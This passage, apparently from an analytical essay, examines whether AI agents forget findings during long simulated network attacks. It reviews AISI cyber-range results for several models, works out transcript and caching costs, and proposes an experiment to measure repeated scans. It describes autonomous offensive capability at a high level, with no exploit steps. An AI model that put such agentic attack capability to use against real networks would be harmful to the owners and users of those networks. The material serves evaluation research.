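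Long runs on this network also test an agent's memory less than their length suggests, because most of the findings were independent, such as default passwords on separate servers. An agent that forgets one weak server out of 8,000 hosts can still score by finding another, but one that forgets a password partway through an attack chain may be unable to continue.

### The UK cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) ranges do require long chains of steps. The Last Ones, for example, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI describes as having 4 subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

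In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks on this range. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. Later reports added newer models and a harder network:

| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs (22 of 32 steps on average) |
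| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which reports the newer Mythos result, gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 instead. The improvement between the two Mythos versions is also uncertain. If they were equally capable, a gap of at least three runs in ten would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

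The newer Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. The April version had failed there, and AISI says it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before it reached the industrial equipment. It is unclear whether forgetting, fixation or missing knowledge caused this.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and each new generation did better than the last at the same budget. The lack of a plateau is evidence that state loss was not a hard barrier within these budgets, because extra tokens would eventually stop helping if it usually kept long runs from progressing. But performance grew only with the logarithm of the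 budget, so each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many tokens. Some of those tokens could have gone on repeated work.

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, the hardest range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

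State loss did not stop the two models in any of the 23 completed runs, but it may still have occurred, since a model that rescans a subnet three times and then breaks in gets the same result as one that scans it once. Repetition also has unusually few consequences on these ranges. AISI notes that its ranges in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and Zero Energy had no active defenders either. On a real network, a needless third scan might reveal the attacker, and repeated password guesses might lock users out.

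GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, but this difference may not involve memory. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports much closer results on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the network attack simulations and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 100% and 85%, respectively.

Small differences like these compound over a long chain. If an attack needs $k$ steps and each works with probability $p$, the whole chain works with probability $p^k$. At $k = 20$, that is 29% for $p = 0.94$ and 4% for $p = 0.85$. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's scores aren't success rates for steps in Zero Energy and agents can retry, but it shows how a modest gain in skill can look like a sudden gain in endurance. AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build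 or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. That ability could explain the difference just as well as better recall could.

### The price of a long transcript

A window that can hold a whole engagement removes the need to cut the transcript, but the price of using it is a reason to cut anyway. If each of $n$ steps adds $s$ tokens and the harness resends the transcript at every call, the total it sends is

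$$s \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A 200-step run that adds 2,000 tokens per step ends with a 400,000-token transcript, but its 200 calls send 39.8 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

Caching lowers the price of those tokens but not their number. The provider stores its processing of the text at the start of the input and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. The table uses invented prices of $5 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached tokens, and it leaves out the cost of output. In the rows with compaction, whenever the transcript reaches 100,000 tokens, the harness replaces it with a 10,000-token summary, which happens four times in 200 steps.

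| How the harness handles the transcript | Tokens sent | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everything, no caching | 39.8 million | $199 |
| Compacts, no caching | 10.5 million | $52 |
| Sends everything, with caching | 39.8 million | $22 |
| Compacts, with caching | 10.5 million | $7 |

On runs of this length, compaction saves $147 per run without caching but only $15 with it, which is a small saving given that each of the four summaries could lose a password. Compaction saves more on longer runs, even with caching, because the cached text still grows at every step. At 500 steps the transcript reaches 1 million tokens, and the run costs about $129 with caching alone and about $19 with caching and compaction.

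Caching does not reduce forgetting, because the model can overlook a fact in cached text as easily as in any other. Some of the remedies also lose the savings from caching. If the harness hides an old tool output near the start of the transcript, everything after that point no longer matches the cache, and the provider charges full price for it on the next call. A long scan can also lose the savings, because providers keep cached text only for a limited time. At the prices above, sending a 400,000-token transcript once costs $0.20 from the cache and $2 without it.

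PentestGPT v2 with GPT-5.2 cost about 1.5 cents per call on the web challenges, 5 cents on single machines and 12 cents on GOAD, judging by its median costs and call counts. Longer runs cost more per call, which is rough evidence that the harness sent more text in each call.

The Zero Energy figures look different, with the fastest run costing about $9.40 an hour and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, which lasted 2.9 times as long, costing about $10.90 an hour. If the model had worked at a steady pace and most of the cost had come from processing a transcript that was never cut, the median run would have cost about 8 times as much as the fastest, or more than $400, but it cost $168. This suggests that the amount of text per call stayed fairly stable, so the model probably worked from summaries, notes or several shorter sessions for much of the run. The inference is loose, because it compares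 one run with a median and hours spent waiting for a password cracker use no tokens. If it is right, Zero Energy tested how well the models and their harness kept records, and it is weaker evidence about long windows.

The same arithmetic applies to AISI's token budgets. If a budget counts every token sent, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to a transcript that is never cut, 10 million tokens allow 100 steps and 100 million allow only 316. Resending old text may therefore explain part of the slow return on larger budgets, in which case a harness that cut the transcript well would get more steps out of the same budget.

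### The missing experiment

A direct test would run one harness and one model against one long target, change only the context window size, and count how often the agent repeats discovery. Salle and colleagues did something close to this with coding agents by varying the compaction threshold, but they measured scores, not repeated work.

GOAD would be a suitable target. The harness could impose windows of 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, of which only the largest would hold all of a typical run, estimated earlier at 351,000 tokens. The harness should delete the oldest text by the same rule each time and keep no external store, since a store would hide the effect of the window. Every run should also have the same number of calls, because runs that stopped early after succeeding would have fewer chances to repeat anything.

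The likely causes predict different results:

| Main cause of the repeats | What happens as the window grows |
|---|---|
| Eviction | Repeats fall until the whole run fits, then level off |
| Context rot | Repeats fall at first, then rise again as the input gets longer |
| Poor planning or unnecessary rechecking | Repeats change little |

Saving the exact input of every model call would make the result much easier to interpret, because a reviewer could check whether the output of the earlier scan was still in the context window when the agent repeated it.

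The experiment would be fairly cheap. Suppose agents repeat four scans per run with a small window and two with a large one. If repeats occur independently, about 12 runs at each window size would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing four sizes would take 48 runs, or about $1,370 and 150 hours at PentestGPT v2's median cost and duration on GOAD. Real runs vary more than this assumes, so a careful team would plan for two or three times as many, and double that to compare an older model with a current one.

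GOAD may be a poor test of current models, which may finish it too quickly to lose any state or may have been trained on public walkthroughs of it. Changing the names, passwords and routes would keep the walkthroughs from helping, but only a longer target would give the models time to lose state. Zero Energy is long enough, and AISI has already run it. Counting repeated scans and rediscovered credentials in the logs of the 23 completed runs would require no new attacks and would give the first rate of state loss for models of this generation on a target that takes them many hours.
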